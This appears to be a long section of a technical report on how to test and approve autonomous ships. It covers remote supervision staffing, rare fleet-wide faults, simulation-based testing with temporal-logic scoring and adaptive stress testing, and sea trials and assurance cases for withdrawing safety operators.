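### Staffing the watch

Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and an employee who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks covers 1,760. The other eight weeks go to leave, sickness and training. A two-person watch therefore takes about ten employees on one vessel and about 10,000 on 1,000 vessels.

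At $80,000 per employee, the watch on a single vessel would cost $800,000 a year. The research drone lost in the Lake Erie collision was worth about $186,000, according to Schuler. A developer can pay for a watch during a trial of a few weeks, but could hardly do so for the working life of a small survey boat.

The industry's answer is to have each operator supervise several vessels. Krogness describes a control centre whose screens show only the most critical information during normal operation. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, another shore crew takes responsibility for some of them.

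How well this works depends on how often the problems overlap. Suppose each vessel needs help once every 42 hours, the rate at which the US Navy's uncrewed ships once had interventions of concern, and each problem occupies an operator for half an hour. If problems on different vessels are independent, a fleet of 1,000 would need:

| Vessels per operator | Operators on duty | Employees | Alerts that arrive while the operator is busy with another vessel |
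|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | None |
| 3 | 334 | 1,670 | 2% |
| 10 | 100 | 500 | 10% |
| 30 | 34 | 170 | 29% |

If each of the 100 operators supervised ten vessels, together they would receive about 24 alerts an hour, and two or three of those would reach an operator already dealing with another ship. Only about 12 operators would be busy at any moment, so a colleague would nearly always be free to help, but would be seeing that ship for the first time. In the Trondheim ferry experiment, even people who had been watching three ferries throughout failed to take over within 20 seconds when they had no warning.

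The assumption that vessels need help independently of one another is also weak, because a gale, a satellite failure or a faulty update can affect many of them at once. If 200 ships needed help in the same half hour, 100 operators couldn't answer them all. A planner should either size the control centre for such a peak, which removes part of the saving, or give the vessels a fallback that keeps them safe until an operator is free.

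Shared supervision also needs its own trial. A safety record from vessels with two watchers each is little evidence that one operator can safely supervise ten. In the example, two vessels in a trial group of ten would need help at the same time about every 41 hours. If the software improved until each vessel needed help a tenth as often, these overlaps would become a hundred times rarer, and the team would wait an average of 164 days to see one. The team would then have to stage overlaps by making two vessels fail at the same time.

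Current practice is far from these ratios. The electric vessel Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, had two people aboard in July 2026 while its owners waited for final approval. In 2026, the US Coast Guard used six Saildrone Voyager drones on the Great Lakes, with human operators who monitored them around the clock and could take manual control (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026).

### Rare faults in a large fleet

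Suppose a software fault appears on average once per 100,000 vessel-hours. Ten vessels running continuously sail 87,600 hours a year between them, so the fault appears about once a year. In a fleet of 1,000 it appears about 88 times a year, or once every four days, even though each vessel is just as reliable.

A substantial trial can easily miss a fault of this kind. The Great Lakes drones were out from April to November, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026). If all six had run without a break for seven months, they would have collected about 30,000 hours, and a fault that appears once per 100,000 hours would have had a 74% chance of staying hidden. The Coast Guard was mainly studying how useful the drones were for its missions. It plans another test period in spring 2027, but after a second season of the same length, the chance of having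 missed the fault in both would still be 55%.

Most appearances of a fault end harmlessly. If one in ten causes a collision, the ten vessels have a collision about once every 11 years, which the public might never notice. The fleet of 1,000 has nearly nine a year. To reduce the larger fleet's rate to one every 11 years, the fault would have to be a hundred times rarer, appearing once per 10 million hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing this would take 30 million hours without the fault appearing, or 342 years for the original ten vessels.

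The accidents may also come in clusters, because vessels with the same software may well make the same mistake in the same fog, whereas human crews would probably make different ones. If a fault needs a particular combination of fog and traffic, one foggy morning in a busy strait could trigger it on several vessels.

An update exposes the whole fleet to this risk at once. A cautious developer might install a new version on ten vessels and watch them for a week. A week without failures gives 1,680 hours of operation, which rules out only failure rates worse than one per 560 hours. At that rate, 1,000 vessels would have about 43 failures a day. The developer should therefore release the update to the rest of the fleet in several steps and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

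### When autonomous vessels meet each other

Early trials take place among crewed boats. If ships meet at random and a share p of them is autonomous, both ships are autonomous in p² of encounters, and exactly one is in 2p(1 − p):

| Autonomous share of traffic | Encounters with one autonomous vessel | Encounters with two | Expected number of autonomous vessels met in a 600-encounter trial |
|---|---|---|---|
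| 1% | 1.98% | 0.01% | 6 |
| 10% | 18% | 1% | 60 |
| 30% | 42% | 9% | 180 |

As the autonomous share of vessels grows from 1% to 30%, encounters between two autonomous vessels become 900 times as common. In a trial at the 1% stage with 600 encounters, only about six would be with another autonomous vessel. Those six would be spread across crossing, overtaking and head-on situations, and across whichever makes of software the other vessels were running.

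Real traffic doesn't mix at random. A survey company's drones work side by side, so they meet each other more often than the formula predicts and meet other makes less often. That leaves even less evidence about encounters between different makes, where it matters most. If 20 different collision avoidance systems are in use, they form 190 pairs, and a developer's own trials cover none of them unless the developer borrows a competitor's vessel.

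Crewed ships pose a related problem because their officers will learn how the new vessels behave. If skippers find that an autonomous ferry always stops for them, some may start cutting across its bow. When autonomous vessels make up 30% of traffic, even their encounters with crewed ships could therefore differ from those in the trial.

Simulations give mixed evidence about how two autonomous vessels get on. Zaccone and Martelli (2023), in *Interaction between COLREG-compliant collision avoidance systems in a multiple MASS scenario*, gave two ships the same avoidance software and no means of communicating. Once a minute, each ship planned a new path on the assumption that the other would hold its present course and speed. They were meant to stay at least half a nautical mile apart. Each of six scenarios ran 2,000 times from random starting points:

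| Encounter | Runs that kept the distance | Closest pass, nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing, open water | 91.7% | 0.48 |
| Head-on, open water | 94.2% | 0.47 |
| Overtaking, open water | 95.0% | 0.04 |
| Crossing around a buoy | 98.8% | 0.06 |
| Head-on, channel | 94.8% | 0.47 |
| Overtaking, channel | 94.9% | 0.01 |

The open-water crossing has the lowest pass rate, but its worst run missed the limit by only 0.02 nautical miles. Overtaking runs pass more often, but their failures are much more dangerous, with the ships as close as 0.01 nautical miles (about 20 metres). Zaccone and Martelli attribute this to the long time the two ships spend side by side at similar speeds. In about one in ten replanning attempts during overtaking, the software found no acceptable new path, so the ship kept to its old one for another minute, in which it would travel about 310 metres at 10 knots.

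*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* reported a better result from simulations of 4,049 critical situations. In some, every vessel ran the same reactive model, and in others, some vessels followed recorded or scripted tracks. When all the vessels ran the model, none collided and about 97% reached their destinations. The two studies used different software and different measures of failure, so they don't contradict each other. Software can cooperate well with copies of itself, but developers have to test whether it does, and a lack of collisions between copies is a poor guide to how the software will behave near a vessel that makes decisions differently.

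Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address that second case in *A negotiation method for cooperative collision avoidance between ships*. They point out that most avoidance algorithms are self-contained, and that ships with different decision logic can each choose a sensible manoeuvre and still conflict. In their method, the autonomous ship negotiates with the crewed one. When two ships are within six nautical miles, would pass less than a mile apart and have conflicting plans, the autonomous ship proposes a course change for whichever ship must give way. The officer on the other ship answers with a short digital message, and the two sides trade offers until they agree. The autonomous ship does most of the calculation and uses each answer to improve its estimate of what the officer will accept.

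The negotiation method resolved conflicts in simulation, but only between two ships at a time. It also needs the officer to answer, perhaps while steering through traffic. Zaccone and Martelli expect manufacturers to use proprietary systems with incompatible communication protocols, at least during the transition, which would prevent many ships from negotiating. A tester would have to check what happens when the other ship replies late, wrongly or not at all.

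The problem is harder with three or more ships. The simplified avoidance system that Sitorus and colleagues stress-tested deals with threatening ships one at a time, in order of priority. If two vessels using this system meet a third ship, each may change course for a different threat, creating a new conflict between the two.

Accident records contain almost no information about these encounters yet. The Maritime Executive describes the July 2025 collision off California as apparently the first high-profile accident between two drone vessels. One of them was adrift, so it doesn't show how two working systems respond to each other. For now, developers have to stage the encounters, preferably with a competitor's boat and with overtaking as a high priority.

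### New hulls and new ports

As fleets grow, their software is also used on hulls and in harbours where nobody has tested it. Suppose a company wants to use 10 hull types in 20 ports, and each combination needs a two-week trial. Testing all 200 combinations would take one team 400 weeks, or almost eight years. If the team could test each hull type once and each port once, it would need only 30 trials, or 60 weeks.

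The shorter programme works for properties that depend on the vessel alone or the port alone, such as stopping distance or the layout of the local channels, but fails for those that depend on both, such as how easily other boats can detect the vessel. Only about a foot of the Lake Erie drone's hull stood above the water, and investigators judged that the radar and AIS equipment typical of recreational boats in the area was unlikely to detect it. The same drone might be reasonably visible in a commercial port where ships have better radar and trained lookouts.

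The NTSB recommended that the drone's owner test its vessels against the kinds of traffic they are likely to meet, and match remote monitoring to each vessel's autonomy, surroundings and mode of operation. Both recommendations make testing depend on where the vessel operates. A company can still reduce its testing considerably by running the full trial in the few combinations that differ most and a short check of detection and local traffic in the others.

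### Whether a fleet can supply its own evidence

Supporters of rapid adoption reasonably reply that a larger fleet gathers evidence faster and spreads the cost of validation over more vessels. A fleet of 1,000 sails 8.76 million hours a year, so it could collect the three million collision-free hours needed to demonstrate a rate of one collision per million hours in about four months, while ten vessels would take 34 years. If the vessels are identical, a $20 million validation programme adds $2 million to the price of each vessel in a fleet of ten, but $20,000 in a fleet of 1,000.

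A large fleet also exposes bad software quickly. If the true rate were one collision per 100,000 hours, ten times the target, a fleet of 1,000 vessels would have its first collision after 100 hours on average. The developer could then stop the fleet, provided it already had a way to do so without leaving some vessels in shipping lanes.

The strength of the reply depends on what the regulator limits. Suppose a country will accept one collision in ten years from the whole fleet, whatever its size. Ten vessels would then be allowed one collision per 876,000 hours, and 1,000 vessels one per 87.6 million. The larger fleet collects hours a hundred times faster but needs a hundred times as many. Either fleet would need 30 years without a collision to show that it met its limit, so adding vessels would not shorten the testing.

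If the limit applies to each hour of sailing, fleet growth helps as much as the supporters say. A per-hour limit is reasonable when an autonomous cargo ship replaces a crewed one, because an equally safe replacement leaves the number of collisions unchanged. It is harder to defend for survey drones that add traffic to a bay where nobody had worked. People who sail there would face more collisions than before, even if each drone were as safe as a crewed boat.

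Under either standard, developers get the evidence only after the vessels are operating among the public. A developer can limit the danger by expanding the fleet only as its record grows. Suppose the fleet has sailed 30,000 hours without a collision, about as many as the Great Lakes drones could have collected in a season. The developer then sets the fleet's hours for each quarter so that, at the highest collision rate consistent with its record, it would have one collision on average. After T collision-free hours, that rate is 3/T per hour, so the fleet may sail T/3 hours in the next quarter, which adds a third to the record. The fleet would start at about five vessels and, if it stayed free of collisions, reach about 340 vessels and a total of three million hours after four years.

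The answer depends heavily on how much risk people will accept. If the limit were a tenth of a collision per quarter, the record could grow by only a thirtieth each quarter, and reaching three million hours would take 35 years. Both calculations assume that the software stays the same and that the fleet keeps working in similar waters. The rule is still worth having because it makes the developer state, before each expansion, how many collisions could occur.

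Those collisions may involve people who never agreed to take part. The Lake Erie drone could not choose its own avoiding action, and the shore pilot was monitoring it only passively. The collision caused one minor injury and about $100,000 of damage to a private pleasure boat. At the time, no industry-wide standards covered how visible such vessels should be or how well they should avoid others. People on other boats in the bay cannot opt out of a trial the way ferry passengers can by not boarding, which is a strong reason to require insurance, public notice and a stopping rule before a fleet expands.

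The final difficulty is that the fleet usually belongs to several companies. Suppose 20 companies operate 50 vessels each. They can't simply add their hours together, because a million clean hours with one company's software is little evidence about another's, but they can share descriptions of what went wrong. If a dangerous situation arises once per 100,000 hours, the 1,000 vessels together encounter it about every four days, while each company encounters it about every 12 weeks. When one company shares a near miss, the other 19 can test their own software against it the same week. Otherwise, each company may have to discover the situation for itself, perhaps through an accident.

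Companies have commercial reasons to keep such records private. According to Reiner, assets such as an operating record that wins over clients and insurers may protect a supplier from competitors better than its hardware does. US Coast Guard officials told Von Ah that they have had too few examples of the technology to evaluate, perhaps partly because companies are unwilling to share proprietary design standards. A regulator could require companies to report interventions and near misses as a condition of each permit, and could publish the circumstances without the source code.

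Accident investigations already make some of this information public, but slowly. In the 26 months before the NTSB reported on Lake Erie, a fault that occurs once per 100,000 hours would have occurred about 190 times in a fleet of 1,000 vessels.

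## Moving tests into simulation and choosing which sea trials to keep

A simulator lets testers create rare situations instead of waiting for a fleet to meet them. In *Charting the Course*, a paper about how the Royal Navy could approve autonomous ships, Oliver expects staged trials to "fall over as an unsustainable proposition" as systems become more complex and edge cases emerge. Oliver proposes running most tests in simulation and using sea trials to check that the simulated results are right.

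The main attraction of simulation is speed. At four encounters a day, testing the 390,625 combinations in an earlier example would take 267 years at sea. If each encounter lasts 20 minutes and 64 copies of a simulator run 20 times faster than real time, a developer could test them all in just over four days. Oliver points out that simulators designed to train ships' officers are less suitable because they run at human speed.

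*Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* lists what such a test system needs. The system has a digital twin, a mathematical model of the ship with its sensors and machinery, and a virtual world that supplies weather, charts and traffic. A test manager generates encounters, runs them, scores the results and searches for failures. The test team then repeats a sample of the encounters at sea.

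### Writing requirements that a computer can score

Nobody can watch 390,625 encounters, so a program has to decide which ones the vessel passed. Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, write each requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about measurements that change over time. If d(t) is the distance between two vessels in nautical miles, and a run lasts from time 0 to time T, a minimum passing distance of half a mile becomes

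G[0,T] (d(t) − 0.5 > 0)

where G means "at every moment in this interval". The program also calculates a robustness value, which measures how comfortably the run passed or how badly it failed. For this rule, it is the smallest margin during the run:

ρ = min (d(t) − 0.5), for t from 0 to T

In the crossing encounter from the first section, the vessels passed 0.97 nautical miles apart after an immediate 40-degree turn, 0.32 after the same turn made late, and 0.25 after an immediate 10-degree turn. The robustness values are +0.47, −0.18 and −0.25 respectively. A search program can use these values to detect whether it is getting closer to a failure, which it could not do with only pass or fail results.

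Passing distance covers only part of the COLREGs. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, write the duty to give way in roughly this form:

G (crossing for time p ⇒ F[p, p+m] clear turn, and F[p, p+2m] no collision course)

Here F means "at some moment in this interval". Once another vessel has been on a crossing course for time p, the give-way vessel has a further time m to make a clear turn, and twice that time to get off the collision course. Rule 8 does not specify these times or how large a clear turn is, so a tester still has to choose them. The formula then applies the same choices to every run.

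If a run has to meet several requirements, its overall robustness is the lowest of the individual values. The tester must first put these values on a common scale, because margins in miles and degrees are not comparable. If a clear turn means at least 30 degrees and the tester divides each margin by its limit, the immediate 40-degree turn scores 0.94 for distance and 0.33 for clarity, so it scores 0.33 overall.

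A run with no encounter automatically satisfies a rule that begins with "if there is an encounter". A developer could therefore report 10,000 passes even though the other ship came near in only 500 of them. To avoid this, Müller and colleagues score the rule's condition and its requirement separately. Their search first steers the ships into an encounter, then looks for a violation.

A vessel can also score well on passing distance while manoeuvring badly. When Patil and colleagues changed the simulated weather from ideal to severe, the closest distance to a head-on ship rose from 701 to 1,137 metres, which would count as safer. But the distance rose because noisy radar data had made the avoidance software switch on and off while the ships were still outside the collision zone. The vessel swerved by up to 55 degrees instead of 31.5, which could cause a second conflict in a crowded channel.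 The requirements should therefore also limit unnecessary turns.

Whether a manoeuvre passes a simulated test also depends on how the simulator defines a collision. Pham and colleagues count one when two hulls overlap, but they note that another simulator, ShipNaviSim, uses a distance of 555 metres as a stand-in for collision risk. The 10-degree turn above leaves 463 metres, so it would pass in their simulator but fail in ShipNaviSim.

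### Generating the encounters

Fixed scenario sets are too small for this work, so testers generate new encounters. Sun, Zhao and Fu (2026), in *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios*, selected 1,094 northbound and 2,310 southbound tracks from a year of AIS records for a small part of the Singapore Strait and trained neural networks to generate similar ones. The networks generated 1,000 tracks for each direction, and the researchers used 192 from each set to construct encounters.

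For a crossing or head-on encounter, the program pairs a northbound track with a southbound one and shifts one of them in time by up to five minutes either way, in 30-second steps. This gives 192 × 192 × 21, or 774,144, combinations. The program keeps a pair only if the ships come within 0.05 nautical miles of each other and, at some moment, are less than half a mile apart and due to pass within half a mile in the next ten minutes. For overtaking, it pairs two tracks going in the same direction.

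The tracks look realistic, but a tester would have to adjust the encounters before using them. The program treats each ship as a point when it measures distance, so some of these near misses could be collisions between hulls. A distance of 0.05 nautical miles is 93 metres, but the median ships on the two routes are 95 and 183 metres long, and half their combined length is 139 metres. The default test window also opens only 100 seconds before the closest approach, and a large ship that has to give way should have acted several minutes earlier.

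A less obvious problem is that recorded tracks already include avoiding action. In the real encounter that Sun and colleagues illustrate, the southbound ship had begun to turn away. If a program copies such a turn into a new encounter, the ship turns to avoid a vessel that is no longer there, without responding to the one it now meets. The researchers acknowledge that their checks do not fully capture how ships respond to each other.

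### Searching for failures

Most randomly generated encounters are easy, so testers use search methods to concentrate on the difficult ones. Torben and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the result of an untested case from similar cases and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. They run some encounters, fit the model to the robustness values, and then run a case whose estimate is low or very uncertain. They stop when they find a failure or when the model's uncertainty is low enough across the whole range of conditions.

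For example, the model might predict a margin of 300 metres in a slow crossing, with a standard deviation of 50 metres, and 500 metres in a fast crossing, with a standard deviation of 300 metres. Two standard deviations below the prediction, the margin is 200 metres for the slow crossing and −100 metres for the fast one. The program should therefore run the fast crossing next, even though its predicted margin is larger.

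Torben and colleagues used the method to test a collision avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel. They report that the method covered the cases in a feasible time and found failures that would have been hard to detect manually or by brute force. But the model assumes that similar cases give similar results, so it may miss what happens at an abrupt switch, such as the one between the head-on and crossing rules.

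Adaptive stress testing trains an opponent to make the system fail. Sitorus and colleagues simulated a ship with a collision avoidance system and two other ships that tried to make it collide. A learning program controlled both opponents by choosing new waypoints for them. Each opponent could receive up to five waypoints, with each change limited to an angle of 30 degrees, and always had to keep moving towards its destination. If the run ended without a collision, the program received a penalty, which grew with the distance by which the opponents missed. It also lost points for abrupt changes of course.

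The researchers used DNV's encounter generator to create 100 starting situations. They compared three learning algorithms, training each five times for ten million steps:

| Learning algorithm | Collisions in 100 cases, first training | Average of five trainings | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation with memory | 68 | 66.8 | 5.4 days |
| The same without memory | 58 | 65.2 | 6.0 days |
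| Soft actor-critic | 54 | 51.8 | 7.1 days |

The researchers expected memory to help because the program sees only part of what is happening inside the simulated ship. The first training seems to support this, but over five trainings the advantage shrinks to 1.6 collisions, less than the variation between trainings. They did not test opponents that change course at random, so we don't know how many collisions those would have caused. In at least two of the 100 cases, neither opponent could have reached the ship.

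The avoidance system was also easy to defeat, because it always slowed down and turned to starboard by a fixed angle, and it dealt with only one threatening ship at a time. The opponents had no avoidance system of their own, so some of the 68 collisions may have been due more to their steering than to the system under test. Müller and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring the opposing ship to obey the traffic rules. They can then attribute a violation to the vessel under test, but their search will miss accidents that start with another skipper's mistake.

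Sitorus and colleagues changed the avoidance system so that it turned to port. Without retraining, the search program caused 19 collisions, down from 68. After ten million more training steps with both versions, it caused 55. A developer who saw only the drop to 19 might conclude that the update had removed most of the danger, when the search program had been trained only against the old version. Developers should retrain the search program after each major change and also rerun the old failures.

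### Why a count of failures is not an accident rate

Sitorus and colleagues distinguish finding a failure from estimating how often failures occur. Their 68 collisions in 100 cases do not mean that the ship would collide in 68% of real encounters, because the search program deliberately chose dangerous ones. To estimate a rate, a tester has to weight each failure by how likely the encounter is in service. If pᵢ is the probability of encounter i in service and qᵢ is the probability that the search chooses it, the estimate from N runs is

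failure probability ≈ (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ) fᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two ships turn towards the vessel at once in one of every 10,000 encounters. A search spends 900 of its 1,000 runs on such encounters, and 600 of those runs end in a collision. Weighting each collision by 0.0001/0.9 lowers the estimated collision rate from 60% to 0.0067%, or one collision per 15,000 encounters.

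The other 100 runs were ordinary encounters, and none ended in a collision. By the zero-failure bound, this rules out only collision rates above 3% in such encounters, or 450 times the estimate. To show that ordinary encounters add no more than one further collision per 15,000 encounters, the tester would need 45,000 runs without a collision, drawn at random from ordinary traffic. The simulator described above could finish them in about 12 hours. A programme therefore needs the search to find faults to fix and the random sample to support a claim about the collision rate.

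The weights are often the weakest part of the estimate. If two ships turned towards a third in 2 of 20,000 recorded encounters, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from one in 83,000 to one in 2,800. The estimated collision rate would then be uncertain by a factor of 30, even if the simulator were accurate. Weighting also can't correct for dangerous encounters that the search never tries.

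Sitorus and colleagues could not have calculated such weights from their search alone. Adaptive stress testing generally looks for the most probable route to a failure, so it needs a probability for everything the opponents do. The study's program used an assumed curve that favours small course changes, and it also rewarded the opponents for heading towards the ship. Neither the curve nor the reward describes how often real ships behave this way.

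### What a simulator can get wrong

The strongest argument against moving tests into simulation is that a million simulated encounters can all contain the same mistake. More runs reduce random error, but not the error caused by a missing wave effect or an unrealistic model of a skipper. Developers may even make the problem worse by tuning their software in the simulator that later tests it, since the software can learn to depend on the simulator's faults.

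Wave forces are hard to calculate even for a moored model, as the overestimates in NTNU's basin showed. Errors in the simulated hydrodynamics, the forces of water on the hull, change how quickly the simulated ship turns. In the crossing encounter, each minute of delay reduces the passing distance by about 150 metres, so a real ship that responds 20 seconds later than the simulated one passes about 50 metres closer. That hardly matters in the open sea but would use up the whole margin in a narrow harbour.

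Simulated sensors are often simpler than simulated ships. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) notes that the Marine Systems Simulator, a widely available library, has elaborate models of vessel motion but no integrated sensor simulation. Patil and colleagues do model a radar, and calculate its range error as

σ = c / (2B√(2S))

where c is the speed of light, B is the radar's bandwidth, and S is the strength of the echo relative to the noise. In ideal weather their position error is about 0.1 metres, and in severe weather it reaches about 60 metres.

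With a 20-megahertz bandwidth, the formula gives a 60-metre error only if the echo is about 130 times weaker than the noise. Even if 60 metres is three standard deviations, the echo is still 14 times weaker than the noise. A real radar would probably not show the ship, but the simulated one keeps reporting a rough position. The simulation tests how the software handles poor data but may not test how it handles a ship that has disappeared from the radar. The radar equations also leave out clutter, the false echoes from waves, though they include rain and fog.

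Other mariners are the hardest part to simulate. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* notes that no standard exists for simulating ships that respond to one another. The ships it simulates follow the rules, which makes them more cooperative than some real skippers. Adaptive stress testing uses opponents that are more hostile than nearly all real skippers. A vessel that does well with both kinds of simulated ship could still confuse a skipper who hesitates, turns the wrong way or waves it past.

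A simulator must itself be checked against sea trials, so critics can fairly object that it does not fully replace them. But this check needs far fewer trials than demonstrating a low collision rate at sea, because the developer can compare distances, turning rates and detection times in every encounter, while collisions almost never happen.

### Predicting a sea trial before running it

The best way to check the simulator is to record a prediction before the trial. The team freezes the simulator and the vessel's software, describes the planned encounter, and simulates it many times with small changes in starting position, wind and timing. It then writes down the range of results it expects and the largest error it will accept. If the team adjusts the simulator after the trial, it may not count the same encounter as a success.

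Encounters in real traffic are difficult to repeat, because the same ships will never meet again in the same place and weather. Oliver recommends starting in simple waters, where the team can use fixed targets and its own boats as well as passing traffic, and then moving to complex ones. The team should record the vessel's motion, speed, heading and position, along with the tide, weather, waves and water depth. It should also keep the camera images, radar tracks and AIS data. Oliver advises collecting as much data as possible from the target boats too, since a single vessel's sensors may misjudge another boat's size and speed. The team can then run the simulator again from the measured starting conditions, which helps to show whether a mismatch with the trial came from an error in the ship model or from a target boat that left late.

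Measurements and simulations both have a margin of uncertainty, and Oliver regards a model as essentially useless if the two margins do not overlap. But overlap alone is too easy a test. If a simulator predicts a passing distance of 300 metres, give or take 300, its margin will nearly always overlap the measured one, and the tester will learn almost nothing. The team should therefore limit the width of the prediction's margin as well as its error.

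Suppose the team accepts an error of up to 60 metres in passing distance. If 59 randomly chosen encounters all fall within that limit, the team can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar encounters would too. It can also add this margin to the required distance in simulation, so that a vessel that must stay 200 metres away from others has to stay 260 metres away in the simulated tests.

Even after 59 good predictions, up to one encounter in 20 could still fall outside the limit, and the dangerous ones may well be among them. The predictions therefore can't prove a collision rate of one in 15,000, and the team should add sea trials of encounters that came close to failure in simulation. According to Oliver, who draws on DNV's recommended practice for simulation models, there is not yet a trusted way to quantify the models' uncertainty. A regulator has to judge the whole body of evidence.

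The predictions also support claims only about the range of conditions they covered. If the trials were run in waves up to one metre and visibility above two miles, a simulated pass in three-metre waves and fog may guide the design, but it should not count towards approval. The team also has to check combinations of conditions, because a simulator can be accurate in rain and in waves but wrong when both occur together. None of the simulation studies by Sitorus, Sun or Patil and their colleagues compares its encounters with measurements at sea, so their failure counts measure how the methods perform rather than how safe a real vessel is.

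### The sea trials worth keeping

Once simulation covers most of the routine encounters, the remaining sea trials should supply what a simulator cannot:

| Trial | What it supplies | How to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor performance | Real echoes and images of small craft in waves, rain and low sun | Record passing traffic and hired target boats |
| Manoeuvring data | The forces on this particular hull | Make turns and emergency stops at several speeds, loads and water depths |
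| Integration | Delays, wrong units and shared power supplies | Run the complete vessel and deliberately break each component's assumptions |
| Lost links | Radio shadows behind ships, cranes and the vessel's own hull | Cut the link before, during and after a turn |
| Human response | Takeover times, and the reactions of skippers who are not part of the test | Stage failures for the safety operators, and record ordinary traffic |
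| Random sample | Errors in the simulator that nobody suspected | Repeat encounters drawn by lot |

Sensor trials don't require the vessel to steer. With the vessel tied up beside a busy channel, its cameras and radar can record hundreds of boats a day at almost no risk. A separate lookout has to log every boat, or nobody would notice the ones the sensors missed. If the team saves the raw data, they can test each new version of the detection software on it.

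Manoeuvring data stay valid after a software update, but the team has to repeat integration and lost-link trials more often. Modular assurance can help the team choose which trials to repeat.

Human response takes the longest to test, since skippers who know about a test no longer behave as they ordinarily would. The need to observe ordinary skippers is the best remaining reason for supervised voyages in gradually busier waters. The team should record when each nearby boat changed course and compare this with what the simulated skippers did. If real skippers turn earlier, later or in another direction, it should correct the simulator and rerun the affected encounters.

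Drawing the random sample by lottery matters because developers prefer to demonstrate encounters that work. An outside tester could draw the cases from the whole simulated set, including those with a low robustness value. If a case is too dangerous to repeat with a real second vessel, the team can use a soft target or simulate that vessel, and should record the substitution.

As a rough illustration, a small vessel might need 20 days of sensor trials, 5 for manoeuvring, 10 for integration, 5 for lost links and 20 for human response. Running 59 sample encounters at four a day would take another 15 days. Many developers could pay for the total of 75 days, but not for three million collision-free hours.

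### An assurance case for withdrawing the safety operator

An assurance case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that claim into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. Oliver recommends an assurance case for autonomous vessels because regulators do not yet have a fixed standard to apply.

Take a small ferry that crosses a harbour by day in waves under one metre. Its developer wants to withdraw the safety operator and claims that the ferry will collide in at most one encounter in 100,000, or ten per million. The evidence might look like this:

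| How a collision could happen | Evidence | Upper limit per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| The software chooses a bad manoeuvre, although its data are correct | One million random simulated encounters without a collision | 3 |
| The sensors miss a boat | 3,000 boats recorded at sea, none missed; one miss in ten leads to a collision | 100 |
| The link fails and so does the fallback | 300 trials at sea without a failure; the link drops in one encounter in 1,000; one failed fallback in ten leads to a collision | 1 |

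Adding three upper limits is cautious, but the total of 104 is ten times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the sensors. A billion more simulated encounters would reduce the total only to about 101. The developer needs 60,000 recorded boats without a miss to bring the sensor limit down to 5 and the total to 9. Simulation has made one part of the evidence quick to gather, but the sensors now determine how long the programme takes, because recording that many boats at 200 a day would take 300 days beside the channel.

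The developer could also narrow the claim. A slower ferry has more time to detect a boat and does less damage if it hits one, and a route away from the rowing club would avoid some of the targets that are hardest to detect. If neither change is enough, the safety operator should stay.

The table relies on several further claims. The simulator must have predicted the sea trial results within its limit, and the simulated traffic must match the harbour's traffic. Oliver warns that evidence from one stretch of water, such as the Solent, shows only that a vessel can cope there. Every necessary intervention during the sea trials must count as a failure, because the operator will no longer be there to make it. The ferry must also detect when the waves exceed one metre and move to its fallback state. The operator may have been making that judgement without anyone writing it down.

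The case also has to explain what happens after approval. Oliver suggests retesting a sample of the software in the validated simulator every three months at first. A developer that releases new software every two weeks would put about six versions into service between tests, so it would be safer to test each release. The case should name the events that bring the safety operator back, such as a prediction that is off by more than the accepted error, or a failure to detect a kind of boat the system had not missed before. IMO's Code would call for full-scale trials even if the case were complete.

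### What the human tester still does

In their 2025 paper for DNV, Vasanthan and colleagues describe how automated testing changes the job of the person who judges the vessel. The tester configures and monitors the automated process, examines its results, makes spot checks and evaluates some cases by hand, but no longer has to invent and watch every encounter. From this work, the tester learns where the system is reliable and where it is not. The paper offers a perspective on the role and includes no experiment, so it does not show how well people perform it.

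Vasanthan and colleagues also argue that testers take on some of the responsibility that navigators used to carry. A tester who approves a bad scoring rule may endanger every vessel that runs the software, whereas a navigator who misreads an encounter endangers one ship. An experienced mariner who replayed a few runs could notice a mistake like the rule that favoured Patil and colleagues' swerving ship.

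Spot checks have the same statistical limits as sea trials. If the scoring program passes a million runs and an expert finds no mistakes in a random 1,000 of them, up to 3,000 of the million could still have been wrongly passed. Reviewing runs that are nearly all scored correctly is also monotonous, like supervising a reliable vessel. The test manager can mix in known failures to check whether the expert is still paying attention. Unlike a safety operator, the expert can stop the replay, go back and ask a colleague.

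Software updates will keep adding to this work. Vasanthan and colleagues note that European rules on marine equipment require manufacturers to consider changes to a product but do not explicitly require them to retest updated software. Until they do, a flag state that allows a vessel to sail without a safety operator should make retesting a condition of approval.
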